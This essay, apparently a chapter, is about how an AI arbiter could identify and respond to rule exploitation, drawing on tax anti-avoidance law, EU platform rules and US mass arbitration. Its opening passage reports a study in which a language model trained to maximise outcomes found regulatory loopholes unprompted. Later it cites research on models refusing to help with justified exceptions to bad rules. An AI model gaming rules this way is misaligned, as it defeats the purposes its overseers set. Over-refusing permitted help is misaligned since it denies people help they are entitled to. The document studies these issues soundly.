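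Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, simulated this kind of patching. They took 32 sets of real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a fairly small language model to score well under the remaining rules. They didn't tell the model to look for loopholes, but whenever it found one, the system added a patch and training continued. On average, the model's strategies matched 61% of the historical amendments. The patching never reached a stable end, because each patch pushed the model towards subtler loopholes.

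The 61% overstates what training added. The same model matched 54% without this training when Liu and colleagues sampled many answers, perhaps partly because its earlier training data described the loopholes. The results also depend on another language model's judgement of what each strategy would achieve. The experiment didn't test whether a general standard would have worked better, but it suggests that an arbiter that relies only on patches will have to keep writing them indefinitely.

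### How anti-avoidance law works

An anti-avoidance rule denies a benefit to arrangements that meet the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Although it is called a rule, it is usually a standard. Prebble and Prebble distinguish avoidance from evasion and mitigation. Evasion means reporting income dishonestly. Mitigation means using a relief that the law clearly offers, such as a deduction for a gift to charity. Avoidance falls between the two and means contriving a transaction, often an artificial one, to escape tax that the policy of the law would impose.

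In a 1986 New Zealand case, the British judge Lord Templeman suggested a way to separate tax avoidance from tax mitigation. A taxpayer who mitigates tax suffers the loss or pays the expense that earns the relief, whereas one who avoids tax gets the relief without bearing the cost. Challenge Corporation, the taxpayer in the case, complied with the letter of the law when it bought a company with heavy losses and set them against its own profits, but it had never suffered those losses itself.

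*The Common Knowledge of Tax Abuse* (Gergen, 2001) describes two more general tests that courts also use. Under the business purpose test, a taxpayer gets the tax benefit only if it had a substantial non-tax reason for the transaction. Under the economic substance test, the taxpayer loses the benefit if it didn't expect the transaction to meaningfully change its position apart from tax.

In the United States, for example, a couple's tax status depends on whether they are married on the last day of the year. Some couples who would have paid less tax as single people divorced in December and remarried in January. The courts refused to treat them as single. But Gergen would accept a divorce that followed a real quarrel over the holidays, even if the couple changed their minds in the new year. The documents and the tax saving could be identical in both cases.

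These tests can't decide a case by themselves. A donor who gives a charity shares that have risen in value often does so for tax reasons, and the charity would rather have cash. No tax lawyer would call this abusive. Gergen concludes that a tax motive and a lack of substance are neither necessary nor sufficient for denying a benefit, because the decision always depends also on what the particular tax rule permits.

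Some countries have written a general anti-avoidance rule into statute. New Zealand's 1976 version cancelled, for tax purposes, any arrangement in which tax avoidance was more than an incidental purpose or effect. Read literally, it would have covered many legitimate transactions. Germany's rule applies when a taxpayer chooses an inappropriate legal route that, compared with an appropriate one, brings an advantage the law didn't intend. The authorities then charge the tax that the appropriate route would have produced, unless the taxpayer shows relevant reasons other than tax for the choice.

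The German rule is the better model for an arbiter because it gives the party something definite to argue against and takes away only the unintended advantage. Under that rule, Bowater's scheme could have been taxed as one sale instead of five.

### Why have a standard nobody can fully predict?

Gergen draws on an economic case for these standards that David Weisbach, another law professor, made in the late 1990s. A simple rule can handle common transactions well and a few odd ones badly. That does little harm while the odd ones are rare, but an undertaxed transaction becomes common once people discover it. The lawmaker can respond by adding detail to the rule, which burdens everybody, or keep the rule simple and use a standard to stop people from seeking out its errors.

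The main objection is that such a standard violates the rule of law, which requires laws to be certain enough to guide people. Most laws have a clear core and uncertain edges, but Prebble and Prebble concede that general anti-avoidance rules may have no clear core, because lawmakers would have specifically prohibited any scheme they could foresee. They compare these rules with a Nazi-era decree in Danzig that criminalised acts deserving punishment according to "sound popular feeling". In Friedrich Hayek's view, people who break a rule they could not have predicted are coerced, and a society shouldn't abandon certainty whenever it becomes inconvenient.

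Vagueness can also make a standard useless. In the 1970s, Australia's chief justice, Garfield Barwick, insisted that parliament define taxes with complete clarity, and his court seldom applied the general anti-avoidance rule. A student named Cridland bought an interest in a farming trust that paid him a dollar a year. The court let him claim tax relief for farmers with irregular incomes, which allowed him to spread his later salary back over his student years.

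Prebble and Prebble reply that avoidance takes advantage of the law's commitment to formality, so a measure against it protects the values that the avoider is exploiting. They also argue that certainty matters less when the party faces a tax bill rather than a criminal conviction. One of them has often asked tax professionals for examples of legitimate deals that clients abandoned for fear of the rule, but has never received one. This is weak evidence because it comes from informal questions at meetings, and deals that never happen leave no court records.

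Their reply carries less weight for most arbiters than for tax authorities. People who buy tax schemes usually have advisers and know they are taking a risk, but a tenant who follows a chatbot's advice may not realize that anyone could object. An arbiter that uses a purpose standard should therefore offer two protections.

The arbiter could offer advance rulings, as tax authorities in many countries already do. A party describes what it plans to do, and the arbiter says whether it would treat the plan as exploitation. The ruling should bind the arbiter if the description was accurate. The arbiter should publish its rulings without names, so that frequent parties aren't the only ones who learn from them. It should also limit how many versions of a plan a party can submit, because otherwise the party could use the rulings to search for loopholes.

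The other protection is a duty to give reasons. The arbiter should state the rule's purpose, the advantage the party gained, the ordinary conduct used for comparison, and the evidence, so that the party can dispute any of them. But a model's stated reasons may not explain its decision, a point the law professor Eric Posner made in an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The arbiter should therefore test its reasons by changing the facts they rely on and deciding the case again. If it says it ruled against a party because five companies were really one seller, it should reach a different result when the companies have different owners.

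### A test with four questions

An AI arbiter can combine these ideas in a test that it applies to every party.

1. **What is the rule for?** The arbiter should take the purpose from material it published before the dispute. If that material supports two purposes and the conduct is consistent with one of them, the party should get the benefit of the doubt.
2. **Does the conduct make sense apart from the advantage?** The arbiter compares it with the ordinary way of achieving the same end and lets the party explain the difference.
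3. **Who bears the cost?** The arbiter should be able to identify the people who are worse off. If there are none, the conduct isn't exploitation.
4. **Would the same finding follow if the other side had done it?** The arbiter exchanges the parties' names and roles, keeps the conduct the same, and decides again in a fresh session. If the answer changes, a human should take over.

The arbiter should find exploitation only if the conduct defeats the rule's purpose, has no adequate explanation apart from the advantage gained, and harms someone else, and if the arbiter would reach the same finding with the parties' positions reversed. This test is deliberately hard to meet.

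Language models seem able to do the basic reasoning of weighing a rule's wording against its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models whether characters had broken simple rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which was meant to keep out disruptive pets. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates the wording but not the purpose, and a man with a badly behaved monkey does the opposite. In the first of five experiments, four models and 115 people all gave weight to both wording and purpose. The models did so even in scenarios written after their training data ended. However, the researchers stated the purpose of each rule, which made the cases easier in one respect.

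Models may still give a rule's wording too much weight when deciding real cases. In one of Posner's experiments, sympathy for a war crimes defendant influenced human judges slightly, while the AI followed the law. Ignoring sympathy is an advantage in a neutral arbiter, but it should still consider the rule's purpose. In *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models decided 128 real criminal cases. Each outcome was compared with the court's judgment and with two flawed ones written by lawyers, one that applied the statute rigidly and one that rested on unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court in 120 cases, and seven of its eight errors were towards rigidity. The open-weight models made many more errors and tended to err towards unsupported grounds.

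Eight misses are too few to establish a pattern for one model, and choosing a sentence differs from identifying an exploit. But the other three commercial models also leaned towards rigidity. In an arbiter, this tendency would help parties who follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, and hurt those who serve the purpose but break the wording. Asking about the rule's purpose first, as a separate step, may reduce the problem.

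### Three cases

#### One café, three companies

After a flood, a city uses an AI arbiter to distribute a limited fund that pays each business at most $10,000. The owner of a damaged café registers separate companies for the kitchen, the dining room and the equipment, and each applies for $10,000.

The grants are meant to help businesses reopen, and the cap spreads the money among them. The three companies share a lease, a staff and a till, and the owner set them up after the city announced the fund, so the separate companies appear to have no use except to collect more money. Two other businesses could lose $10,000 each as a result. If the arbiter would reach the same conclusion about any other applicant, it should treat the companies as one business and award one grant.

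An owner who has run three cafés through three companies for years should receive three grants. All the money goes to one person, but each grant reopens a café.

#### The burnt heater

An online marketplace gives refunds only for goods returned in the manufacturer's box. A customer's new heater catches fire and destroys its box. She buys an empty box for the same model, returns the heater in it, and asks for her money back. The seller complains that she bought the box purely to qualify for a refund.

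The seller is right about her motive, since she had no other reason to buy an empty box. An arbiter that looked only at motive would rule against her. But the rule exists so that sellers can resell what they get back, and nobody can resell a burnt heater. The seller loses only the refund it owes for a faulty product. If a seller used a replacement box to return a burnt heater to its own supplier, the arbiter should allow that too.

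The customer should therefore win, and she should have won even if she had admitted that she had no box. The rule's wording is defective because it covers faulty goods, where the rule serves no purpose. The arbiter should record the defect so that someone can correct the rule for future cases.

Models may be especially bad at this kind of case. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75% of these requests, although they engaged with the case against the rule in 57.5% of their responses. They were acting as assistants, and a model that won't help someone break a bad rule might still judge that person fairly. Designers should test this by including faulty rules and checking whether the right party wins.

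#### Forty complaints on the eve of an election

A social network hides any post that someone reports for revealing private information, and its AI arbiter then reviews the report. The night before a local election, a campaign reports 40 of its rival's posts, all at least three weeks old. Two give a volunteer's home address. The other 38 mention only the address of the rival's public office.

The network hides posts during a review to protect people from harm while they wait. The campaign might have an innocent explanation for the timing, but the 38 complaints protect nobody, and they obviously benefit the campaign by hiding the posts on polling day. This harms the rival, the voters, and people with urgent complaints further back in the queue. The arbiter should also judge the case with the two campaigns swapped, since bias in the model would do serious damage here.

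The arbiter should restore the 38 posts immediately and keep the other two hidden, because the complaints about those two serve the rule's purpose whatever the campaign's motive was. The arbiter can decide each complaint on its merits in minutes, which removes the campaign's advantage without anyone having to prove what the campaign intended. An arbiter should look for this kind of solution before accusing anyone of exploitation.

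### How many of the accused are honest

Suppose 10,000 parties come before an arbiter and 2% of them, or 200, exploit a rule. A detector catches 90% of the exploiters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest parties. It therefore flags 180 exploiters and 490 of the 9,800 honest parties, so the share of flagged parties who are exploiters is

180 / (180 + 490) = 27%.

Nearly three in four of the parties the detector flags are honest, even though it may look accurate. There are 49 honest parties for every exploiter, so even a low error rate among the honest ones produces many false positives. The table shows what happens when one of the figures changes.

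| Change | Exploiters flagged | Honest parties flagged | Exploiters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Detector catches every exploiter | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| Detector flags only 1% of honest parties | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20% of parties exploit the rule | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Catching more exploiters barely makes the detector's flags more reliable, so designers should concentrate on reducing false positives. They also need to know how common exploitation is, because the same detector can be fairly reliable for a widely abused rule and mostly wrong for a rarely abused one. The arbiter can estimate this by having people fully investigate a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones. If 2% of cases involve exploitation, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten of them, so the estimate would be rough.

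#### Automatic action

If the arbiter automatically rejected every flagged claim, it would wrong 490 honest parties to stop 180 exploiters. A flag should therefore trigger only steps that are little trouble for an honest party, such as a request for an original document.

#### Evidence of intent

To be 95% sure that a flagged party is an exploiter, the arbiter needs further evidence that an exploiter is about 52 times as likely to show as an honest party is. An internal email that explains the scheme might be strong enough. In one case that Gergen cites, a court gave great weight to an in-house memo on a transaction's tax benefits. Polished prose, an unusually long filing or the use of a chatbot is far too weak, because many honest parties would show the same signs.

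Evidence of intent will also become scarcer as parties delegate more to AI agents. Liu and colleagues' model found loopholes when its only instruction was to get a good result. A party whose agent does this may have no incriminating emails and may not understand what the agent did. The arbiter can still remove the advantage, because the four questions are about the conduct and its effects. But it should impose a penalty only if it has evidence of what the party knew.

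#### Human review

If each of the 670 flagged cases takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 223 hours, or six weeks of work for one person. That is manageable for an arbiter with 10,000 cases. An arbiter that doesn't have the staff time should make its detector less sensitive, even though it will miss more exploiters.

A second detector with the same error rates could reduce the work. If its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would flag 162 of the 180 exploiters again but only about 25 of the 490 honest parties, raising the share of exploiters among those flagged to 87%. But two models that read the same file will often make the same mistakes. If the second wrongly flagged all 490 honest parties again, it would create false confidence in the flags without removing any of the errors.

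Human reviewers can fail in a similar way if they assume a flagged party has done something wrong. The arbiter should therefore mix unflagged cases with flagged ones without labeling them, and give reviewers the filings and the party's explanation but not the detector's score. If reviewers find exploitation about as often in the unflagged cases as in the flagged ones, the arbiter should stop using the detector.

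## Sanctioning abuse and changing an exploited rule

An arbiter can cancel the advantage a party gained by exploiting a rule. But that party can try again, and so can anyone who has heard how the exploit works. To prevent this, the arbiter can sanction the party or change the rule.

### Suspending people who abuse a complaints system

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets people notify an online platform of content they believe is illegal, and lets users complain about the platform's decisions. Some people use these rights to harass an opponent or overwhelm the moderators. Article 23 therefore requires platforms to suspend processing notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

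1. The platform publishes its policy on misuse in its terms and conditions. The policy has to cover how long suspensions last and give examples of what the platform takes into account.
2. The platform identifies notices or complaints that are manifestly unfounded, meaning that a layperson could see they were baseless without any substantive analysis. A notice that turns out to be wrong only after a lawyer has studied it doesn't count.
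3. It decides whether the person submits them frequently. The Act sets no number. The platform has to weigh how many the person sent in a given period, what share of all their notices these made up, how serious the misuse and its consequences were, and what the person intended, if it can tell.
4. It warns the person, explains why it may suspend them, and tells them how to challenge a suspension.
5. If the abuse continues, it stops processing their notices or complaints for a reasonable period.
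6. The person can contest the suspension, and a national regulator oversees the platform's decisions.

Counting baseless notices protects people who send few notices, while measuring the share that are baseless protects those who send many. Someone whose only notice is baseless has a failure rate of 100% but has hardly burdened anyone. A photo agency that sends 100,000 notices a month, 200 of them baseless, has many failures, but they are only 0.2% of its total.

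The campaign that reported 40 of its rival's posts on the eve of an election would do badly on both measures, because 38 of those reports were baseless. But Article 23 would not have stopped it that night, because the platform has to give a warning first. A later suspension might also go too far, because the other two reports concerned a volunteer's home address, and a suspended campaign could not report the next such post.

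An arbiter can often avoid this problem by withdrawing only the privilege that the party abused. The social network could keep reading the campaign's reports but leave the reported posts up until it had reviewed them. The Act does something similar with trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. If one sends many inaccurate notices, the platform has to tell the regulator, which suspends the organisation's trusted status if it sees good reason to investigate. A suspended organisation loses its priority but can still send notices like anyone else.

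### How often platforms suspend people

Platforms must report how many suspensions they impose under Article 23. For the first half of 2025, Google's *EU DSA Report* lists 67 suspensions for unfounded legal notices across its services, and 40,355 for unfounded complaints on Google Shopping alone. Google usually sends a written warning before it suspends someone for unfounded notices. During the suspension, which lasts up to six months, it closes the person's requests without assessing them. The person can appeal by post.

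YouTube doesn't restrict complaints. Google Maps and Google Play don't accept repeat complaints, so they have no suspensions to report. That limit treats all users alike and makes suspensions unnecessary, but it also prevents an honest user from complaining again after finding new evidence.

Meta's *DSA Transparency Report Facebook* (2025) lists zero Article 23 suspensions for illegal content, and Meta had no figures to report for unfounded notices or complaints. Yet in the same six months, Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU under its own rules and restored about 862,000 accounts after appeals. The Article 23 figures are therefore a poor measure of how much abuse there is or how strictly a platform responds to it.

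More recent figures also need caution. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) audited the first reports in the European Commission's new standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. They found data quality problems at all eight platforms they studied, including differences between what the same platform reported in two places.

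If Google Shopping wrongly suspends someone as an abusive complainant, that person loses a remedy that usually works. Of the complaints that Google decided, 73% succeeded, and most complaints on the service came from people whose own listings or accounts Google had restricted.

### False copyright notices

A false copyright notice can get someone else's work taken offline before anyone has judged the claim. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice keeps its protection from copyright lawsuits over users' posts. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice. The platform then normally waits 10 to 14 business days before restoring the material, and leaves it down if the sender of the original notice sues. A false notice can keep a competitor's advertisement or a critic's video offline for two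 weeks or more, at almost no cost to the sender.

The main remedy is section 512(f) of the same law, which makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes copyright. The word "knowingly" makes the section hard to use. *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) concerned a notice against a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice, but that an honest belief is enough, even if a court would disagree. The victim therefore has to prove what the sender was thinking, and the damages may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

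Article 23 avoids part of this difficulty, because a notice can be manifestly unfounded whatever its sender believed. But it applies only to people who abuse the system frequently, and it does not compensate the victim.

The platforms' figures show how many opportunities there are for abuse, but not how many copyright notices are false. In the first half of 2025, Google removed about 2.4 billion web addresses from its search results over intellectual property, mostly after copyright notices. It also lowers the ranking of sites that attract many valid notices, so a false notice that Google accepts may do further damage. By comparison, 67 suspensions is very few, although Google handles copyright removals worldwide and the two figures may not cover the same people.

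Over the same period, Meta received 111,270 appeals against intellectual property removals of ordinary Facebook content and restored 23,341 items. Some of those removals may have followed false notices, while others may have resulted from Meta's own mistakes or honest disputes over who had a licence.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an exploit gains a party 100, and the arbiter catches one attempt in five. If it only cancels the gain when it catches someone, the exploiter keeps 100 in four attempts out of five, or 80 on average. To make the exploit a losing bet, the arbiter has to add a penalty F that costs more than 80 on average. Since the exploiter pays it only one time in five, F must be more than 400. For any gain G and any chance p of catching the exploiter, the condition is

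F > G(1 − p)/p.

This assumes that the arbiter never penalises an honest party. If it does so with probability q, honest parties also expect to lose qF, which makes honesty less attractive. Exploiting the rule brings in G(1 − p) − pF on average and being honest costs qF, so the penalty deters only if

F > G(1 − p)/(p − q).

The table shows the penalty needed and what it costs honest parties.

| Situation | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest party |
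|---|---|---|
| One exploiter in five caught, no honest party penalised | 400 | 0 |
| The same, but 5% of honest parties penalised | 533 | 27 |
| Half of exploiters caught, 5% of honest parties penalised | 111 | 6 |
| One in five caught, 5% of honest parties penalised, but the exploit gains only 10 | 53 | 3 |

In the second row, an honest party with a good claim worth 20 would do better not to file it, because the average penalty exceeds what the claim could bring in. The penalty drives away some of the people the procedure is meant to serve. If it also deters every exploiter, only honest people pay it. Among 1,000 honest parties, 50 would pay 533 each.

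The third and fourth rows show better options. If the arbiter catches half of the exploiters instead of a fifth, it can reduce the penalty by almost 80%. If it changes the rule so that the exploit gains 10 instead of 100, it can reduce the penalty by 90% without improving detection. When exploitation is rare, most of the parties a detector flags may be honest, so an arbiter should be reluctant to make up for poor detection with a large penalty.

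The formula also ignores differences between parties. A company with hundreds of cases can treat a penalty of 533 as a business expense, while a tenant may be unable to pay it or too frightened to risk it. A temporary suspension avoids some of these problems because it limits future abuse without imposing a debt, but it can do little against someone who opens another account.

### How fees meant to protect consumers became leverage

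Penalties do little when an exploit breaks no rule. American companies have faced this problem with mass arbitration, in which lawyers file hundreds or thousands of similar individual claims against one company.

The companies' own contracts helped create it. Many companies require their customers to take disputes to private arbitration and forbid them to join a class action, in which one case settles the claims of a whole group. A customer who has lost $50 can't sensibly pay a lawyer to pursue the claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that states could not require companies to accept class arbitration of small consumer claims. Judge William Fletcher (2024) recounts in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entm't* that for several years afterwards, claimants' lawyers saw no practical way to bring large numbers of these claims.

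Arbitration providers charged the business most of the fees, which made a single claim affordable for the customer. *The Evolution of Mass Arbitration*, by Harris, Masha and Swinton, describes the fees under the ordinary consumer rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The customer paid $225 to file. The business paid a filing fee of $375 or $500 and a case management fee of $1,400 or $1,775, depending on the number of arbitrators. For 1,000 claims, the business therefore owed between $1,775,000 and $2,275,000 before any arbitrator heard a claim, whether or not the claims had merit.

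These fees made even a hopeless claim worth settling. A business certain to win would still save money by paying each claimant $1,000, as long as it settled before the fees fell due. So lawyers had a reason to sign up as many clients as possible without checking their claims carefully. Harris and colleagues report that some lawyers filed claims without enough proof that their clients had agreed to arbitrate, and that observers had found duplicate claims and fictitious claimants.

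According to the National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), by a law firm that defends companies, mass arbitration first appeared in 2018 and 2019. The early cases concerned workers' pay, and lawyers found many of the claimants through online advertising. After the Covid pandemic, it spread to other fields, particularly privacy, where laws often provide fixed damages without proof of harm and thousands of people may have visited the same website or used the same app.

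The AAA received 92 mass arbitrations in 2024, containing about 280,000 individual claims, or roughly 3,000 per arbitration. Cases that closed that year ended as follows.

| Outcome | Consumer cases | Employment cases |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 59% | 77% |
| Award by an arbitrator | 1% | 2% |

Another 30% of the consumer cases ended in dismissal. Awards to consumers averaged $10,131. In the first half of 2025, the AAA closed 26 more mass arbitrations with at least 37,648 claimants, and none was dismissed on the merits.

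The National Law Review article treats these figures as evidence that lawyers file claims they never expect to argue. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with companies settling a large number of sound claims. Since arbitrators decided so few cases, nobody can tell from the outcomes what share of the claims had merit.

### New fees and grouped cases

The AAA introduced new rules for mass arbitrations filed after January 2024, which apply when claimants file 25 or more similar cases. The claimants' lawyers must affirm that the information in each case is correct to the best of their knowledge, and can face sanctions if they break this duty. A process arbitrator then checks whether the claims meet the filing requirements and settles other preliminary questions. The AAA also starts a mediation for the whole group of cases, though either side can opt out.

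Each side pays a small fee for the whole group of claims at the start, and larger fees only for claims that get past the process arbitrator. The costs below are for 1,000 consumer claims, calculated from the fees that Harris and colleagues list.

| AAA fees for 1,000 claims | Claimants owe | Business owes |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, at the start | $225,000 | $1,775,000 to $2,275,000 |
| New rules, at the start | $3,125 | $8,125 |
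| New rules, if the AAA appoints arbitrators for all 1,000 claims | $150,000 | $737,500 |

The last row is the running total at that stage, and leaves out the process arbitrator's hourly pay, which the business also covers.

The new rules remove nearly all of the initial pressure on a business to settle, but some of it returns when cases go to a hearing. Harris and colleagues estimate that hearing 500 cases could cost a business more than $5 million, or over $10,000 per claim, assuming each takes 30 hours of an arbitrator's time. The business would therefore still have a strong reason to settle weak claims. The process arbitrator can remove a claimant who never bought the product, but cannot reject a genuine customer's claim because it is weak.

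JAMS, another large provider, introduced its own rules in May 2024 for groups of 75 or more claims. They apply only if the parties' agreement adopts them. JAMS charges one filing fee of $7,500 for the whole group, and the claimants pay at most $2,500 of it. A process administrator can group the claims and assign one arbitrator to many of them. This saves a lot of money because JAMS charges its appointment fee per appointment, not per claim.

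Some companies have refused to pay their arbitration fees. In *Frazier v. X Corp.* (2025), a lower court had ordered the owner of Twitter to pay more than $10 million in fees for a mass arbitration by former employees. A federal appeals court reversed the order, holding that federal arbitration law leaves fee disputes to the arbitrators. Four other federal appeals courts had made similar rulings. These decisions weaken the claimants' leverage, but they could also create a new exploit, because a company that forces its customers into arbitration may be able to stall their claims by not paying the fees.

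### Why a court rejected New Era's rules

Live Nation, a concert promoter, and its ticket-selling business Ticketmaster tried to protect themselves by changing arbitration providers. In 2021 they were asking a court to send ticket buyers' antitrust claims to individual arbitration, and they expected that winning would bring thousands of separate cases. On 21 June they became the first subscriber to New Era ADR, a company founded in 2020, which offered businesses protection from mass arbitration for an annual subscription. New Era published its rules for mass cases later that day, and Ticketmaster wrote them into its terms of use on 2 July.

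Under these rules, New Era could group similar cases and assign them all to one arbitrator. The claimants, the company and the arbitrator would each choose one test case, called a bellwether. The decisions in these three cases would become precedent for everyone else in the group, including people who filed later.

In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the agreement. It held that the agreement was unconscionable under California law, meaning its terms were too one-sided and the company had imposed them too unfairly for a court to uphold. In the opinion, Fletcher objected to how Ticketmaster introduced the new terms and to four features of New Era's rules.

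Ticketmaster's new terms took effect as soon as it posted them and covered tickets people had already bought. Using the website counted as accepting them, and customers often had to return to the site to use their tickets. Ticketmaster also promised individual arbitration in the terms but adopted rules that grouped the cases. Live Nation's own lawyers struggled to explain those rules in court.

Fletcher's first criticism was of the bellwether procedure. The test cases were confidential, so other claimants could not take part in them and might not learn of a decision until the company used it against them. The company was a party to every case, so it saw everything. Claimants could ask to leave the group only after the test decisions and a settlement conference, and then only by showing that their case had no issues in common with the others.

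The parties also had no right to obtain documents from each other. Each side could upload only ten files of up to 25 pages, and closing arguments could not exceed 15,000 characters. The companies' brief to the lower court, which dealt only with whether the dispute belonged in arbitration, was about 66,000 characters long.

These limits applied to both sides, but claimants had to prove their case and the company held most of the evidence. If an AI arbiter sets equal limits on submissions, they are fair only if the party with the burden of proof has enough room to make its case and can get the documents it needs.

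The terms also let either side appeal an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), but neither side could appeal a refusal to grant one. In practice, only customers would ask for an injunction, so only Ticketmaster could use this right.

The fourth problem was the choice of arbitrator. New Era could replace an arbitrator at its own discretion. Mensch, in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment*, adds that the right to disqualify the arbitrator belonged to each side rather than each party. A single customer therefore had to persuade everyone else in the group to use it, while the company could decide alone.

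The Supreme Court left the ruling in place in October 2025, but its reach is still disputed. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) argues from the companies' side that the decision depends on New Era's unusual rules and that claimants' lawyers are reading it too broadly. But Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2024) explains that the Ninth Circuit also ruled on a second ground, that New Era's procedure wasn't the kind of arbitration the Federal Arbitration Act covers. That reasoning could threaten other procedures that decide many people's claims through a few test cases.

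#### What courts have accepted since

In 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed JAMS to combine more than 100,000 privacy claims against an entertainment company into one arbitration. Separate filing fees could have exceeded $12 million. One claimant asked for an order requiring individual arbitration. The court refused, noting that JAMS had combined the cases under its own rules and that the company had remained willing to arbitrate. The contract banned class actions but not consolidation, in which the claimants remain parties. The court also noted that the claimants had repeatedly rejected proposed arbitrators, and concluded that they wanted to use the fees to force a settlement.

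The JAMS case differed from *Heckman* because the entertainment company had not commissioned the rules for its own dispute and the claimants had a real say in who would decide. The AAA's rules have similar strengths, because a process arbitrator settles the preliminary questions and the rules don't bind absent claimants to secret test cases. The same reasoning should therefore protect the AAA's rules, although the ruling concerned only JAMS.

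Courts have also upheld some bellwether clauses. The National Law Review describes a California case in which the judge accepted one partly because the claimant could have left arbitration once a mass arbitration began. Another judge accepted a clause that paused the legal deadline for filing a claim while people waited, though that decision was later vacated because the court lacked jurisdiction. A third judge criticised a clause that gave claimants no relief from unreasonable delay.

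### Whose abuse was it?

Claimants' lawyers can point out that the companies wrote the arbitration clauses, chose the provider and its fee schedule, and required every customer to bring a separate case. When thousands of customers did so, the companies complained about the cost. On this view, the fees merely gave the companies a reason to take small claims seriously, which they had avoided doing since *Concepcion*.

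The companies reply that they agreed to pay for hearings, and that the lawyers don't want hearings. The National Law Review article calls mass arbitration an abusive tactic for extracting settlements from companies over meritless claims. Harris and colleagues accept that mass arbitration is not inherently improper, but say some lawyers have exploited the fees.

Both sides have a point, because the same filing can contain honest and dishonest claims. The old fees gave every claim the same leverage. A customer with a real loss who files alongside 999 others is using the fee rule as intended, even if the combined fees pressure the company. A lawyer who adds fictitious customers to increase the bill is cheating, and one who files claims without caring whether they have merit is exploiting the rule.

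For that reason, penalizing everyone who took part in a large filing would have been a poor solution. It would have punished honest customers and left the incentive in place for the next group. Lawyers who invent claimants deserve sanctions, and the AAA makes these easier to impose by requiring lawyers to vouch for each case. The remaining problem was the fee schedule, which had to be changed.

### Conditions for a neutral repair

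Changing a rule can itself favor one side, as Ticketmaster's change did. The history of mass arbitration suggests that a change should meet five conditions.

An arbiter should apply a rule change that could affect who wins only to disputes that arise after the change. This avoids what happened to Ticketmaster's customers, who bought tickets under one procedure and then found themselves under another. For administrative changes, such as a new fee schedule, the arbiter can use the date of filing, as the AAA did. It can still avoid rewarding an exploit in a pending case by applying a purpose test, if it published that test before the dispute began.

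The arbiter should also send notice of the change to the people it affects, in words they can understand, and give them time to adapt. Posting the change on a page and treating anyone who happens to visit as bound by it is not real notice.

The new rule should place the same burden on both sides in practice as well as in its wording. The clause on appeals covered "either you or us", but could help only one side. The arbiter can check for this by listing who would have used each provision in its past cases. If the same side would nearly always have benefited, the arbiter should ask what that side has done to need the provision, and whether the other side needs a matching one. For example, a right to appeal against an injunction should come with a right to appeal against its refusal.

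People with good claims must have a practical way to bring them. The ban on class actions didn't meet this condition when no affordable alternative existed, and a bellwether procedure doesn't meet it if claimants can be stuck waiting for years. Fees also affect whether people can bring claims. Under the European Union's rules for disputes with online platforms, settlement bodies are free or nearly free for users. The platform pays the fees if it loses, and a user who loses doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith. This protects honest users who turn out to be wrong but still allows sanctions for abuse.

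Finally, someone other than the party that gains from a rule change should approve it. New Era described its service as protecting clients from mass arbitration, and the lower court found a "remarkable degree of coordination" between New Era and Live Nation's lawyers. The Ninth Circuit ruled without deciding whether New Era was biased. The AAA and JAMS are more independent, but they also depend on businesses to name them in contracts. A panel from both sides should approve an AI arbiter's rule changes, and a regulator should decide if the two sides cannot agree.

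Suppose an online marketplace charges a seller $20 whenever a buyer opens a dispute, and charges buyers nothing. A group opens 5,000 nearly identical disputes over a $15 phone charger. The seller owes $100,000 in fees, so it would save $25,000 by refunding every buyer before the fees fall due, even if the chargers all work.

If the AI arbiter can decide each dispute for 50 cents, the marketplace can charge the seller that amount instead, and only after confirming that the buyer bought a charger. The fees for 5,000 real buyers fall to $2,500, so the seller has no reason to pay claims it would win. The seller can submit its technical evidence once for all the disputes, and every buyer can see it and respond. Each buyer still gets an individual decision, so the marketplace doesn't need to bind anyone to a test case. A seller of faulty chargers still has to refund its buyers.

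If the marketplace announces the new fee, the group could rush to file more disputes before it takes effect. The marketplace can reduce this risk by giving only a few days' notice, which is acceptable here because buyers pay nothing under either schedule and don't have to do anything differently. If the change also required buyers to keep their packaging or photograph a fault, the marketplace should give much longer notice and apply that requirement only to later purchases.

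## Staying neutral when sanctions fall unevenly

When an arbiter sanctions one group more often than its rivals, that group may cite the difference as proof of bias. Sometimes the group is right, because the rule is slanted or the arbiter enforces it selectively. But sanctions will also be uneven under a fair rule if one side breaks it more often.

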